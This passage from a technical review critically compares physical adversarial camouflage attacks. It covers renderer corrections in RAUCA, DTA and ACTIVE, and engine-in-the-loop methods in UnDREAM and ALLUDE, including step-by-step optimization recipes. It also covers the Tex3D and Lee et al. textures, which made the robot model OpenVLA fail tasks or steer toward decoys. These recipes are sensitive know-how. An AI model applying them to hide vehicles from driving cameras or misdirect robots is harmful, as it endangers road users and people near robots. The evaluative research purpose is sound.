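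A success is more informative than a failure here. At clear noon, DETR always detected the car with the noise texture and never detected the one with the RAUCA texture, so in that view RAUCA worked against a new detector and in a new engine. Zhou and colleagues had built their renderer to reproduce CARLA's lighting, which probably helped.

RAUCA's weaker results over the four views are harder to explain. Unfamiliar distances don't seem to be the cause, because its training images showed the car from 5 to 20 meters, which includes the whole range of the tight orbit, yet it did slightly better in the wide orbit at 20 to 30 meters. The remaining possible causes are the detector, the engine and the particular camera heights.

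*ALLUDE* includes YOLOv11, Faster R-CNN and DETR, and users can add other detectors. Running YOLOv3 on the same thirteen scenes would remove the change of victim detector for FCA and RAUCA. If FCA still scored 1.00 at clear noon, the new detector could not explain the result, leaving only the renderer, the texture conversion and the choice of view as possible explanations.

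## Differentiable renderers corrected to match the engine

DTA and ACTIVE, which kept most of their effect in the Unreal 4 test, both used renderers trained on images from Unreal. Several attacks now use a differentiable renderer and correct its images to resemble the engine's. Some make the correction with a neural network, others with a better formula for reflected light.

### A correction learned from a white car

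RAUCA's renderer, Neural Renderer Plus, adds a single part to the renderer that FCA used. Neural Renderer still handles the car's shape, the camera and the position of the texture. A second network, which Zhou and colleagues call the environment feature extractor, supplies the light and weather. They trained it on cars in known colors:

1. Place the Audi e-tron somewhere in CARLA, set the sun's height and the fog, and take a picture from a known camera position.
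2. Without moving anything, repeat the picture with the car in each of nine flat colors: red, green, blue, magenta, yellow, cyan, white, black and gray.
3. Cut the car out of every picture with CARLA's segmentation camera.
4. Give the extractor only the white car. It returns two maps, a multiplier and an addition for each pixel.
5. Have Neural Renderer draw the car from the same position in one of the nine colors, with its usual plain light.
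6. Compute corrected picture = plain picture × multiplier + addition.
7. Compare the result with CARLA's picture of the car in that color, and adjust the extractor to shrink the difference.

The training set had 69,120 images from 30 locations and 16 combinations of sun and fog. Once the extractor is trained, the attacker optimizes only the texture. The detector then receives the corrected rendering of the car, pasted into the CARLA background.

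The multiplier and the addition fit the physics well. In the earlier example of a shaded car door, the plain renderer turned a red paint value of 0.80 into 0.64. Before exposure, the engine produced 0.224, with 0.160 from the paint and 0.064 from reflected sky. A multiplier of 0.25 and an addition of 0.064 reproduce this exactly (0.25 × 0.64 + 0.064 = 0.224), and they stay correct at that pixel for any other red paint value. The effect of fog has the same form, because fog scales the surface's color and adds its own.

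Exposure and tone mapping make the engine's value deviate from a straight line between its values for black and white paint. With the exposure doubled and the tone curve x / (1 + x), the deviation is less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The harder problem is that one picture of a white car doesn't determine both the multiplier and the addition. White paint on that door has a red value of 0.264, and a multiplier of 0.33 with no addition would give the same result. The extractor has to infer the two numbers from the rest of the picture, for example from the sharp outline of a reflected roof. It learns to do this from the other eight colors, because a black car shows the addition almost by itself. An attacker with access to the engine could avoid most of the guesswork by also photographing the black car at each location and solving for the two numbers.

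The correction can't fix every difference from the engine. The maps don't change with the texture, so they can't reproduce light that bounces off one painted panel onto another. Neural Renderer still determines which texture points reach a pixel, so the correction doesn't remove the false patterns that appear on distant cars without mipmaps.

### How the other learned corrections differ

The idea of learning the engine's lighting came from *DTA*, which uses no mesh renderer. It shifts, scales and rotates a repeating 16 × 16 pattern as a single flat sheet to line it up with most of the car's surface in each view. A network then applies the lighting through four maps (subtract, add, multiply, add). The training cars were painted in 50 randomly chosen solid colors, so errors in placing a pattern could not affect training. These errors do affect the attack, because a car is not a flat sheet.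 *DTA* acknowledges this and varies the pattern's position, size and rotation at random to compensate.

*ACTIVE* replaces the flat sheet with its projection along three axes. It found two of the four maps redundant and kept only the multiplier and the final addition. This change, along with using nine training colors instead of 50, cut the training set from 281,250 pictures to 50,625 and the training time from 20.4 hours to 3.7, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unpainted parts of the car, such as windows and tires, the learned multiplier removes the pattern and the learned addition restores the original glass or rubber.

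The end-to-end version of RAUCA, whose gradients reach the UV image, keeps the extractor but cuts its training time from 120 minutes to 9 per epoch, or pass through the training set. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the maps for a location don't depend on the car's color, so one pass through the extractor can serve all nine colors. Neural Renderer's plain drawings don't depend on the location, so they need rendering only once.

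Pretraining the extractor on a mixture of cars, a simple boat and basic solids cut the training it needed to adapt to an Audi A2 from 26 epochs to 5, and to an airplane from 132 to 24. This helps an attacker who wants to cover many vehicles, because only the extractor needs new training for each one.

In CNCA, Lyu and colleagues add environment features of this kind to PyTorch3D and search over the diffusion model's input instead of the texture.

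*TACO* (2024), an attack on truck detection built around Unreal Engine 5, uses a network in a less restricted way. A differentiable renderer draws the patterned truck, and a photorealistic rendering network then takes that image as input, along with a depth map and an image of the same truck in gray. The pattern is therefore an input to the correction, which could let the network learn effects that a fixed multiplier and addition can't express, such as blur between neighboring pixels. The risk is that the optimizer can find patterns that the network renders incorrectly. *DTA* kept the pattern out of its network's input for a related reason, to prevent overfitting.

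| Attack | What places the pattern on the vehicle | What supplies the light |
|---|---|---|
| DTA | One flat projection per view | Network with four maps |
| ACTIVE | Three projections, chosen by surface direction | Network with two maps |
| RAUCA | Neural Renderer, colors stored per triangle | Network with two maps |
| RAUCA, end-to-end | Neural Renderer, UV image | Network with two maps |
| CNCA | PyTorch3D, UV image | Learned environment features |
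| TACO | Differentiable renderer | Network that also receives the patterned drawing |

### Better formulas for reflected light

A renderer can also match the engine more closely without training images. The OPDR renderer, which Liu and colleagues use in their 2026 work on vehicle camouflage, does not assume matte paint and lets the term f of the rendering equation vary with direction. For glossy paint, f is large when the outgoing direction is close to the mirror image of the incoming one, so a highlight moves across the hood as the camera moves.

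The formula should carry over to a new car or new weather more easily than a trained network, provided the attacker knows the material and the light. But it models only the effects its designers included. A network trained on the engine's pictures can pick up a building's shadow across a door because the shadow is visible on the white car, whereas with a formula someone has to supply the shadow's shape. OPDR's soft edges also bring back the partial transparency that hard-edged renderers avoid.

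The same group built a related renderer for camouflage against drones, described in *Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection via Physics-Driven Rendering*. It simulates global illumination, surface reflectance and the atmosphere, which matters more for a camera high above the ground.

*Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) varies light and material inside the renderer, so the texture has to work under a range of conditions. This is a form of expectation over transformation and is not designed to match any particular engine. The renderer can't bend or fold the object, so the method suits cars much better than clothing.

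*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* attributes the poor real-world results of earlier camouflage partly to training images that lacked photorealism and partly to the way attackers transferred patterns to real vehicles. Its two-renderer method, PAV-Camou, addresses the transfer problem by adjusting how points in the flat texture map to points on the 3D model.

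### Scenes rebuilt from pictures

Instead of correcting the car's light, an attacker can rebuild the whole scene from pictures in a form that returns gradients. A neural radiance field is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a color and a density. Gaussian splatting stores the scene as a large number of soft, colored blobs. Both compute a pixel by blending samples from front to back:

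pixel = Σ c_i × α_i × Π (1 − α_j) over all samples j in front of i

Here c_i is the color of sample i and α_i its opacity. If a front sample has color 0.2 and opacity 0.6, and a fully opaque sample behind it has color 0.9, the pixel's color is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.48. Every step is differentiable, so the detector's gradient can flow back to the colors.

A reconstruction made from an engine's images contains the engine's shadows, reflections and background, so the car no longer has to be pasted into a scene. But the reconstruction records how the original paint looked under the original light, while an attacker needs to know how a different color would look in the same place. Relightable versions of Gaussian splatting try to separate paint from light, the same problem that RAUCA's extractor solves with its nine colored cars.

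Blending also causes error. In the example, the front sample could be the car's door and the solid sample a bright wall behind it. The wall then supplies three quarters of the pixel's value (0.36 of 0.48), which would never happen with a solid door in an engine. An optimizer can then use the wall's color as part of its pattern.

### How closely the corrected pictures match

*DTA* reports a mean squared error of 0.00068 between its network's pictures and CARLA's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical error is therefore 0.026, or about 7 of the 255 brightness levels. The average appears to cover the whole frame, including the blank area around the car, where a perfect match is easy. If the car fills a quarter of the frame, the typical error on the car is about 13 levels.

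A distant car covers few pixels, so without an adjustment, errors on it would have little effect on the extractor's training. Zhou and colleagues therefore multiply each picture's loss by the frame's area divided by the car's area, which gives a car that fills 5% of the frame a weight of 20.

Their average error, measured only on the car, seems to be in brightness levels:

| Distance | Without the weight | With the weight |
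|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 7.22 | 6.50 |
| 10 m | 6.91 | 5.51 |
| 15 m | 7.14 | 5.53 |
| 20 m | 6.76 | 5.23 |

The figures for the end-to-end version are harder to use. Its reported mean absolute error is 0.00019 and its reported mean squared error is 0.00174. If no individual error is larger than 1, the mean squared error can't exceed the mean absolute error, so the two figures must be on different scales.

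More importantly, all of these errors come from cars in a single flat color, so they measure how well the correction handles light but not whether a pattern is misplaced or blurred. In *ACTIVE*, its network and DTA's scored almost the same on structural similarity (0.985 and 0.986, where 1 means identical images), yet in Unreal 4 the ACTIVE texture kept far more of its success than the DTA texture. According to the supplement, *ACTIVE* used its own network when it rebuilt DTA for comparison. The difference likely comes from the projection, the random adjustments and the loss function, none of which a flat-color test measures.

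A more useful figure would be the error between the corrected renderer's image and the engine's image of a car with the finished adversarial texture.

### Experiments that swap one part

The clearest evidence for a learned correction comes from the original RAUCA study, which tested each of two renderers with each of two sets of training images. Each entry is YOLOv3's AP@0.5 in CARLA, with the attack's success in brackets. The AP@0.5 for the plain car was 0.70.

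| Training images | Neural Renderer | Neural Renderer Plus |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of weather | 0.60 (14%) | 0.42 (40%) |
| Sixteen kinds of weather | 0.64 (9%) | 0.30 (57%) |

The victim model and test images were the same for all four textures. Adding the extractor raised success by 26 points with one kind of weather and by 48 points with sixteen. Varied weather helped only the corrected renderer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that without the correction, fog and darkness appear only in the background, so the car stands out more and the optimizer learns from a less realistic picture. Adding varied backgrounds therefore does not by itself show that a texture is robust.

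*ACTIVE* tested the projection in a similar way, keeping the lighting network and averaging over five versions of the loss. The plain car's AP on YOLOv3 was 0.93.

| Projection and random adjustments | Average AP@0.5 |
|---|---|
| Simple projection | 0.59 |
| Three-axis projection | 0.46 |
| Simple projection, random brightness, contrast, size and position | 0.41 |
| Both changes | 0.24 |

The random adjustments alone helped slightly more than the accurate projection. This fits the selection argument, because the optimizer can overfit to a learned correction just as it can to a plain renderer, and random adjustments make that harder.

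The gain from correcting the light also depends on the rest of the setup. In the end-to-end study, which used sticker-like material and random adjustments, the plain renderer's texture already had an 88% success rate on YOLOv3, and the correction raised this to 98%. In the first study, the correction raised success on the same detector from 9% to 57%.

In the end-to-end study, about 70% of RAUCA's improvement over FCA came before the light was corrected. Averaged over six detectors, the car's AP was 0.452 with FCA's published texture. It fell to 0.201 with a new texture made using FCA's renderer but the RAUCA team's own loss, weather images, material and adjustments. Correcting the light lowered it further, to 0.091.

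### Does the renderer set the upper limit?

Liu and colleagues argue that the renderer largely sets the upper limit on an attack's performance, so they replaced the renderers of several older attacks with OPDR and optimized the textures again. The older attacks became more successful, but none matched the group's new attack, JMOF.

This supports the view that a better renderer leads to better textures. The strength of that support is less clear, because the results appear only in a chart and the description of the experiment doesn't specify which program rendered the scored images. It was probably CARLA, which the group used in its other simulator tests. If it was OPDR, the new textures had the advantage of being tested in the renderer used to optimize them. The experiment also didn't re-render the older attacks' textures, since the optimizer produced new ones.

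Liu and colleagues also conclude that better rendering alone can't produce a universal attack. They made two versions of their attack that used OPDR with a single surrogate model, either YOLOv3 or the transformer-based Swin-T. Both did well overall but poorly on detectors unlike their surrogate, such as ConvNeXt and RTMDet. Although both used the same renderer, the Swin-T version transferred better to convolutional detectors than the YOLOv3 version, because its gradients were more similar to those detectors' gradients.

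The other experiments kept the renderer and removed one part of the full attack at a time. An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

| Version of the attack | Four surrogate models | Other convolutional detectors | Other transformer-based detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| Without the loss on the detector's output | 40.7% | 41.7% | 47.0% |
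| Without the loss on its internal features | 57.9% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 63.7% | 67.9% | 66.5% |
| Without random gaps in the texture | 70.0% | 75.9% | 73.4% |

With OPDR throughout, success on the surrogates ranged from 41% to 77% depending on the loss. These rates include views in which the detector would have missed a plain car too. The test views extended to 40 meters, so the texture probably didn't cause some of the misses, but this should affect every row about equally.

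A texture from a crude renderer can also match one from a good renderer, which a true upper bound would rule out. In the end-to-end RAUCA study, the texture from the uncorrected Neural Renderer left the average AP at 0.201, slightly better than the 0.220 of the ACTIVE texture, which came from a renderer trained to imitate Unreal. The comparison isn't entirely fair to ACTIVE, whose small repeating pattern has to work on any car. Still, a plain renderer with suitable training images, material and random adjustments was enough to match it.

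I would therefore treat the renderer as one strong influence among several. It limits what the optimizer can learn from its gradients, but not necessarily how well the resulting texture can work. The evidence also suggests that the surrogate models matter more when the victim detector is dissimilar to them.

### CARLA as a partly familiar test

FCA used CARLA for the backgrounds but not to light the car. RAUCA trained its extractor to reproduce CARLA's images of the car, so CARLA's lighting is already built into the optimization. Zhou and colleagues test at new locations and in new weather, which rules out simple memorization of scenes, but the car, its material and the engine's way of lighting it remain the same. The same qualification applies to the high success that DTA and ACTIVE retain in Unreal 4.

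This kind of attack can adapt closely to its test through the choice of training images. For the end-to-end version, Zhou and colleagues switched to the sticker-like material, randomly varied the camera positions and changed the sun's heights. Two of the four original heights were below the horizon, and CARLA renders both equally dark, so half of the original images showed night. Together the changes cut the average AP from 0.17 to 0.082. Part of the gain may come from training on the material used in the test.

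Photographs test CARLA-trained corrections outside their training data. Zhou and colleagues photographed their stickered 1:12 toy cars in sunlight, shadow and darkness. The table compares success in these photographs with success in CARLA in weather that was new to RAUCA. Both columns average over the same six detectors and measure success relative to the plain car.

| Texture | CARLA, new weather | Photographs | Ratio |
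|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | 39% | 20% | 0.50 |
| DTA | 54% | 28% | 0.51 |
| ACTIVE | 68% | 46% | 0.68 |
| RAUCA, original | 77% | 48% | 0.63 |
| RAUCA, end-to-end | 88% | 52% | 0.58 |

Every texture, including FCA, lost a third to a half of its success, so the photographs were a harder test in general. The textures from corrected renderers did not lose a larger share than FCA, which suggests that their success did not rest mainly on quirks of CARLA's lighting.

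ACTIVE's advantage over FCA was nearly as large in the photographs (27 points) as in CARLA (30 points). The end-to-end RAUCA texture beat ACTIVE by 20 points in CARLA but by only 5 in the photographs, and it beat the original RAUCA texture by 12 points in CARLA but by only 3 in the photographs. Much of the gain from the newest corrections therefore seems to be specific to CARLA.

The camera positions may explain some of this. Zhou and colleagues report photographing the toy from 5 and 10 centimeters, which at its scale corresponds to about a meter from a real car. The textures were trained on views from 2.5 meters or more. A gap between the two tests therefore includes the effects of viewpoint and printing as well as lighting.

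## Attacks optimized with the engine in the loop

RAUCA and similar attacks train a renderer on the engine's images once, before optimizing the texture. An attacker can instead have the engine render the car again after every change to the texture. The detector then receives engine frames, with their shadows, reflections and fog. But the engine still returns no gradient, so the attacker needs another way to find out which changes would help.

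### Imitating the engine, or searching by trial

Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019), in *CAMOU*, trained a clone network, which imitates the simulator and the detector together. Given a camouflage pattern, it predicts the score that the detector would give a car painted with it. The attack alternates between two jobs:

1. Paint patterns on the car in the simulator, run the detector on the frames, and train the clone to predict the scores.
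2. Hold the clone fixed and search for the pattern with the lowest predicted score, then go back to step 1.

The clone is an ordinary neural network, so backpropagation through it gives a gradient for the pattern. The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's internals, because the clone learns only from the detector's scores. However, the attacker has to train a new clone for each new detector. The clone is also least reliable on patterns unlike its training data, and a search for the lowest prediction tends to lead to such patterns. Going back to step 1 corrects these errors but requires more rendering.

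CAMOU repeats one small tile across the car, which reduces the number of color values to optimize. A tile of 16 × 16 points has 768 color values. Changing one value per frame at 60 frames per second would take about 13 seconds per view, compared with nearly two and a half days for a texture of 2,048 × 2,048 points. However, a repeated tile can't put different patterns on the hood and the doors.

In 2020, researchers working in CARLA searched for the pattern directly, without the clone. They enlarged a small grid of colors into a mosaic, repeated it over the car, and looked for better colors by trial. This method needs neither the detector's gradient nor the renderer's, but it needs many frames. Testing 10,000 candidate patterns from 100 views each would take a million frames, or 4.6 hours at 60 frames a second. The search gets only a score for each candidate, with no information about which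 colors helped, so the number of frames needed rises quickly as the pattern gets finer.

### UnDREAM's borrowed gradient

Backpropagation through the detector works on any image, including a frame from Unreal. Only the renderer's part of the gradient, ∂image/∂t, is missing. In UnDREAM, Phute and colleagues take that part from Mitsuba:

gradient = (∂D/∂image at Unreal's frame) × (∂image/∂t from Mitsuba)

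Neural Mesh Renderer also pairs an ordinary image with a derivative from a different calculation. According to Phute and colleagues, earlier attacks that placed patches inside a simulation estimated the gradient from two-dimensional image transformations, so they only worked on flat objects. UnDREAM can handle any shape because Mitsuba has the object's full mesh.

A script first rebuilds the scene in Mitsuba:

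1. It reads the camera's and the object's positions and rotations from the Unreal sequence, a scripted shot, and fills in the frames between the recorded points.
2. It converts them to Mitsuba's coordinates. Height is the third coordinate in Unreal and the second in Mitsuba, so an object at (3, 5, 2) moves to (3, 2, 5). The swap also turns Unreal's left-handed system into Mitsuba's right-handed one.
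3. It writes one Mitsuba scene file per frame, in which the object should appear exactly where it does in Unreal's frame.
4. It puts the starting texture on the object.

Rendering the object in plain white is a quick way to check the conversion. The converted object may point the wrong way when its pitch in Unreal is 90 degrees up or down, because two of the three rotation axes then line up.

The attack then repeats five steps:

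1. Unreal renders every frame of the sequence with the current texture.
2. When the frames are ready, the detector runs on them and the program computes the loss.
3. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss for each pixel.
4. Mitsuba converts the pixel gradients into a gradient for each texture value.
5. The attack updates the texture, and Unreal loads it onto the object for the next round.

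The update in step 5 usually follows projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves every texture value up or down by the same fixed step and then clips it to stay within a set budget of the original. The direction depends only on the sign of the gradient, so PGD tolerates some errors in Mitsuba's lighting. If 50% of a change in the paint reaches the image in Mitsuba and 80% in Unreal, the gradient has the wrong size but the right sign, and the step is the same.

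Lighting errors can still reverse the sign of the texture gradient when one texture point appears in several frames. Suppose that brightening the point's pixel by one unit lowers the detector's score by 0.3 in a sunny frame and raises it by 0.4 in a shaded one. In Unreal, 80% of a change in the paint's brightness reaches the pixel in the sunny frame, and 20% in the shaded one. Brightening the paint by one unit therefore changes the total score by −0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.16, which helps the attacker. If Mitsuba lights both frames alike, so that 50% of the change reaches the pixel in each, the computed change is −0.15 + 0.20 = +0.05, and the attack darkens the paint instead.

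Position errors are more serious, because they send the gradient to the wrong texture points. The same happens if a tree stands in front of the object in Unreal but is missing from the Mitsuba scene, because the gradient for the tree's pixels then goes into the texture behind it. A quick test would catch most of these problems. The attacker moves the texture slightly along the borrowed gradient, renders it in Unreal, and checks whether the score changes by roughly the predicted amount.

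### What the UnDREAM results cover

Phute and colleagues presented UnDREAM at the data-mining conference PAKDD in 2026. They demonstrated it by attacking DETR on a scene of a person walking in a park, using PGD and Auto-PGD, a version of PGD with momentum. The budget in the table is the largest allowed change to a texture value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Budget | Classification accuracy | Detection mAP |
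|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 0.78 | 23.8% | 29.5% |
| Auto-PGD | 0.78 | 28.5% | 33.7% |
| PGD | 1.00 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Auto-PGD | 1.00 | 9.5% | 6.9% |

A budget of 1.00 is no limit, and 0.78 allows nearly any color, so the attacks are not subtle. The sample also seems small. The accuracies correspond to 2, 5 and 6 correct images out of 21, which suggests a test on 21 frames or a small multiple of 21.

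The results show that a borrowed gradient is good enough to find a strong texture in Unreal, but not that Unreal's frames made the attack stronger than a conventional one. Testing that would require a second texture for the same object, optimized entirely in Mitsuba with the same budget and number of steps, then scored in Unreal. Phute and colleagues didn't include this comparison or report a score for random noise. They also describe no separate test scene, so the scores appear to come from the frames used for optimization.

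### Whether Unreal is in ALLUDE's loop

ALLUDE, the successor to UnDREAM, also combines Unreal and Mitsuba, and Phute and colleagues describe its optimization as end-to-end. The compiled libraries of Unreal, Mitsuba and PyTorch conflict on Linux, so ALLUDE runs Unreal in one process and starts a separate process for Mitsuba and the detector at every iteration.

According to the supplement, this second process renders a batch of frames through Mitsuba with the current texture, computes the detector's loss on those images, passes the gradient back through Mitsuba, and updates the texture. Unreal's process captures the scene and loads the new texture.

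According to this description, Unreal runs in the program's loop, but its lighting does not affect the loss. The detector runs on Mitsuba's images, as in a conventional attack, and Unreal supplies the camera and object positions. The captured frames might also serve as backgrounds, but the supplement does not describe such a step. In UnDREAM, by contrast, the detector runs on Unreal's frames.

If ALLUDE's optimizer worked only on Mitsuba's images, its scores in Unreal are re-rendering results, but retained success can't be calculated from them without matching Mitsuba scores. Optimizing only in Mitsuba would also complicate the claim by Phute and colleagues that they optimized and scored each attack under the same weather, because they list the lack of complex weather as a limitation of Mitsuba. The released code could show which images the optimizer used.

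### A hundred sampled attacks

ALLUDE offers four attack algorithms, ten objects, five camera paths, nine weather conditions and three detectors, which make 5,400 combinations. Phute and colleagues tested 100 of them, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the sample evenly over the options for each factor, so each object appears in ten configurations. For each configuration, they optimized a new texture against the same detector that later scored it, limiting changes to half the brightness range.

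The paper excludes the 14 configurations in which the detector missed the plain object. In 40 of the remaining 86, the attack pushed mAP@50 below 0.5, the paper's criterion for success. In 62 of the 86, it lowered the score by at least 0.10.

To find out which factors mattered, they fitted a logistic regression, a model that predicts the chance of success from the five factors. They then removed one factor at a time and measured how much worse the model fitted, using McFadden's pseudo-R²:

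pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the model) / (log-likelihood without any factors)

With 40 successes in 86, the log-likelihood without any factors is −59.4. The drop of 0.22 for the object therefore corresponds to a log-likelihood loss of about 13.

| Factor | Highest and lowest success rate | Drop in pseudo-R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Traffic light 100%, fire hydrant 0% | 0.22 | 0.002 |
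| Camera path | Raised still camera 78%, flyover 20% | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Weather | Rates not listed | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Attack algorithm | 57% and 41% | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Detector | Faster R-CNN 56%, YOLOv11 38% | Below 0.01 | 0.75 |

Attacks succeeded on eight of ten buses and four of eight cars, but on only one of ten pedestrians. Part of this difference comes from the setup. Each object appears in just one place, so its effect can't be separated from that of its surroundings. The attack could also repaint only the pedestrian's clothes and the face of the stop sign, while it could repaint all of every other object. Phute and colleagues list stop signs among the objects with plenty of surface for a texture attack, yet the attack hid only three of ten of them.

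The results only partly support their conclusion that success falls as the camera path becomes more complex. Success was lowest for the flyover and highest for the raised still camera, but it was only 41% for the still camera in front of the object, compared with 65% for the tight orbit and 45% for the wide orbit.

The sample is too small to show that the other factors don't matter. The model has 26 adjustable terms for 40 successes. With about 29 scored configurations per detector, the margin of error on each detector's rate is around 18 percentage points, so a real gap between 38% and 56% could easily go undetected. The same detector served as both surrogate and victim, so the result for detectors doesn't measure how well a texture transfers between detectors.

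The four algorithms' similar success rates also raise doubts about how much the optimization contributed. FGSM updates the texture for a single iteration, while AutoAttack runs twenty iterations through four methods, the last of which is a random search. All four algorithms start from random noise. If one iteration does about as well as twenty, some of the successes may come mostly from the noise, which hid a car from DETR almost completely in several of ALLUDE's weather scenes. The sample includes plain objects as a control but no objects with unoptimized noise, so the share of the 40 successes that needed optimization is unknown.

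The attacks were also short. PGD used at most 400 image gradients per configuration, compared with 62,500 for FCA. ALLUDE's 46.5% success rate therefore doesn't show how vulnerable these objects are to longer attacks.

### Robot simulators and the closed loop

In driving tests with a scripted camera, the attack doesn't affect the camera's path, but when a robot's camera is mounted on its arm, a texture that turns the arm slightly also changes every later frame. This gives researchers a second reason, besides realistic lighting, to run the simulator during optimization.

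For Tex3D, Chen and colleagues drew the background in the simulator MuJoCo and the attacked object in nvdiffrast. The table gives, for each of four sets of tasks, how often the robot model OpenVLA failed when the object had its ordinary texture:

| Renderer | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo alone | 15.6% | 11.8% | 23.6% | 45.4% |
| MuJoCo with nvdiffrast | 16.8% | 12.2% | 24.4% | 45.8% |

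There is no matching comparison for the adversarial texture. It made OpenVLA fail 95.8% of the Spatial tasks, and the main text doesn't specify whether MuJoCo or nvdiffrast rendered the object in those trials.

Chen and colleagues also compared images from the two pipelines at the same optimization step and found a structural similarity close to 1. That is encouraging, but *ACTIVE* and DTA had nearly equal similarity scores, and their textures retained very different amounts of their attack success in Unreal.

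Optimization matters more in the Tex3D results than in ALLUDE's sample. Averaged over the four sets, OpenVLA failed 24.1% of tasks without an attack, 31.1% with random noise on the object and 88.1% with the Tex3D texture.

To focus the attack on critical moments, such as the start of a grasp, Chen and colleagues ran the camera images through a pretrained image encoder and gave more weight to frames where its output changed quickly. This raised the failure rate to 88.1%, from 82.1% when every frame counted equally. Keeping the background in MuJoCo cut the time per optimization step to 7.2 seconds, from 24.8 when nvdiffrast rendered the whole scene, and gave a slightly stronger texture.

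Lee and colleagues used the same kind of split image to lure a robot arm toward a mustard bottle. At each iteration, the arm moved for ten steps under the influence of the current texture, and the optimizer updated the texture using the resulting views. The distribution of views therefore shifts as the texture improves, whereas expectation over transformation normally samples views from a distribution that the attacker fixes in advance.

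This setting also changes which attack goal works best. Optimizing just to disturb the robot's actions made the arm fail to reach its real target in only 15% of episodes, because the bottle slipped out of view and the robot recovered. Optimizing to steer the arm toward the bottle kept the bottle in view and raised the failure rate to 82%.

The order of training views also affected the attack's success. Starting with distant views, which fix the coarse pattern, and finishing with close ones brought the arm to the bottle in 80% of episodes. The rate was 67% with the reverse order and 74% with all distances mixed throughout.

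Lee and colleagues then printed textures for a cube and a cylinder and tested them on a real robot in two settings:

| Setting | Object | Robot went to the object, simulation | Real robot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cube | 71.6% | 60.0% | 0.84 |
| A | Cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% | 0.96 |
| B | Cube | 72.8% | 50.0% | 0.69 |
| B | Cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% | 0.71 |

Each real-world rate comes from 30 trials, so the individual ratios are rough. The ratios reflect every difference between simulation and reality, including printing and the camera, so the renderer accounts for at most part of the loss.

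### The bias returns

UnDREAM optimizes its attack on frames rendered in Unreal. Its 6.9% mAP therefore has the same weakness as an ordinary attack's score in Neural Renderer or PyTorch3D, because both are measured in the renderer used for optimization.

An optimizer can exploit rendering errors specific to Unreal. Unreal's Lumen system only approximates indirect light, and its errors follow patterns that a camera or another engine wouldn't produce. Taking the rendering gradient from Mitsuba limits this a little, since Mitsuba's derivative carries no information about how Lumen would respond to a new texture. But the detector's part of the gradient is still computed on Unreal's frames, which contain those errors.

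Overfitting can also happen to one view, even when the engine, the weather and the detector stay the same. Phute and colleagues optimized ALLUDE's own texture for the Audi against DETR, at clear noon from a raised still camera, with no limit on the colors. Here are its mAP@50 scores in Unreal at clear noon, next to those of random noise:

| Camera | Random noise | ALLUDE texture |
|---|---|---|
| Raised and still (the view it was optimized for) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
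| Still, in front of the car | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Flyover | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Tight orbit | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Wide orbit | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The texture hid the car completely in the view it was optimized for, while noise did not. From the three moving cameras it did no better than noise, and on the flyover it did clearly worse. The change of viewpoint accounts for the entire drop. RAUCA's texture, which Zhou and colleagues optimized for many views and a different detector, did better from all three moving cameras.

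Testing on new scenes and camera paths in the same engine would expose this kind of overfitting, but not dependence on Unreal itself, because Unreal lights the new scenes with the same code. Detecting that dependence requires a second engine or a ray tracer. Suppose a texture hides the car in 93% of the Unreal frames used in optimization, in 80% of frames from new Unreal scenes, and in 50% of frames when Blender renders those new scenes. The first drop comes from the scenes and the second from the renderer. An evaluator who skipped the new Unreal scenes would see only the combined drop.

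An older version of Unreal would be a convenient intermediate test for Unreal-based attacks. ALLUDE's library contains CARLA's towns and cars in Unreal 5.7, and the same models exist in the CARLA release that runs on Unreal 4.26, which lacks Lumen. Because the two versions share much of their code, success in both would be weaker evidence of transfer than success in Unity or Blender. But failure in the older version would show that the texture depends on how Unreal 5 renders it.

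A game developer who wants to hide players from cheating software only needs to test the texture in new scenes, because it will only be used in that engine. Someone who wants to predict what a car's camera would see also needs to test it in a second renderer, with a plain car and a noise texture as controls in both renderers.
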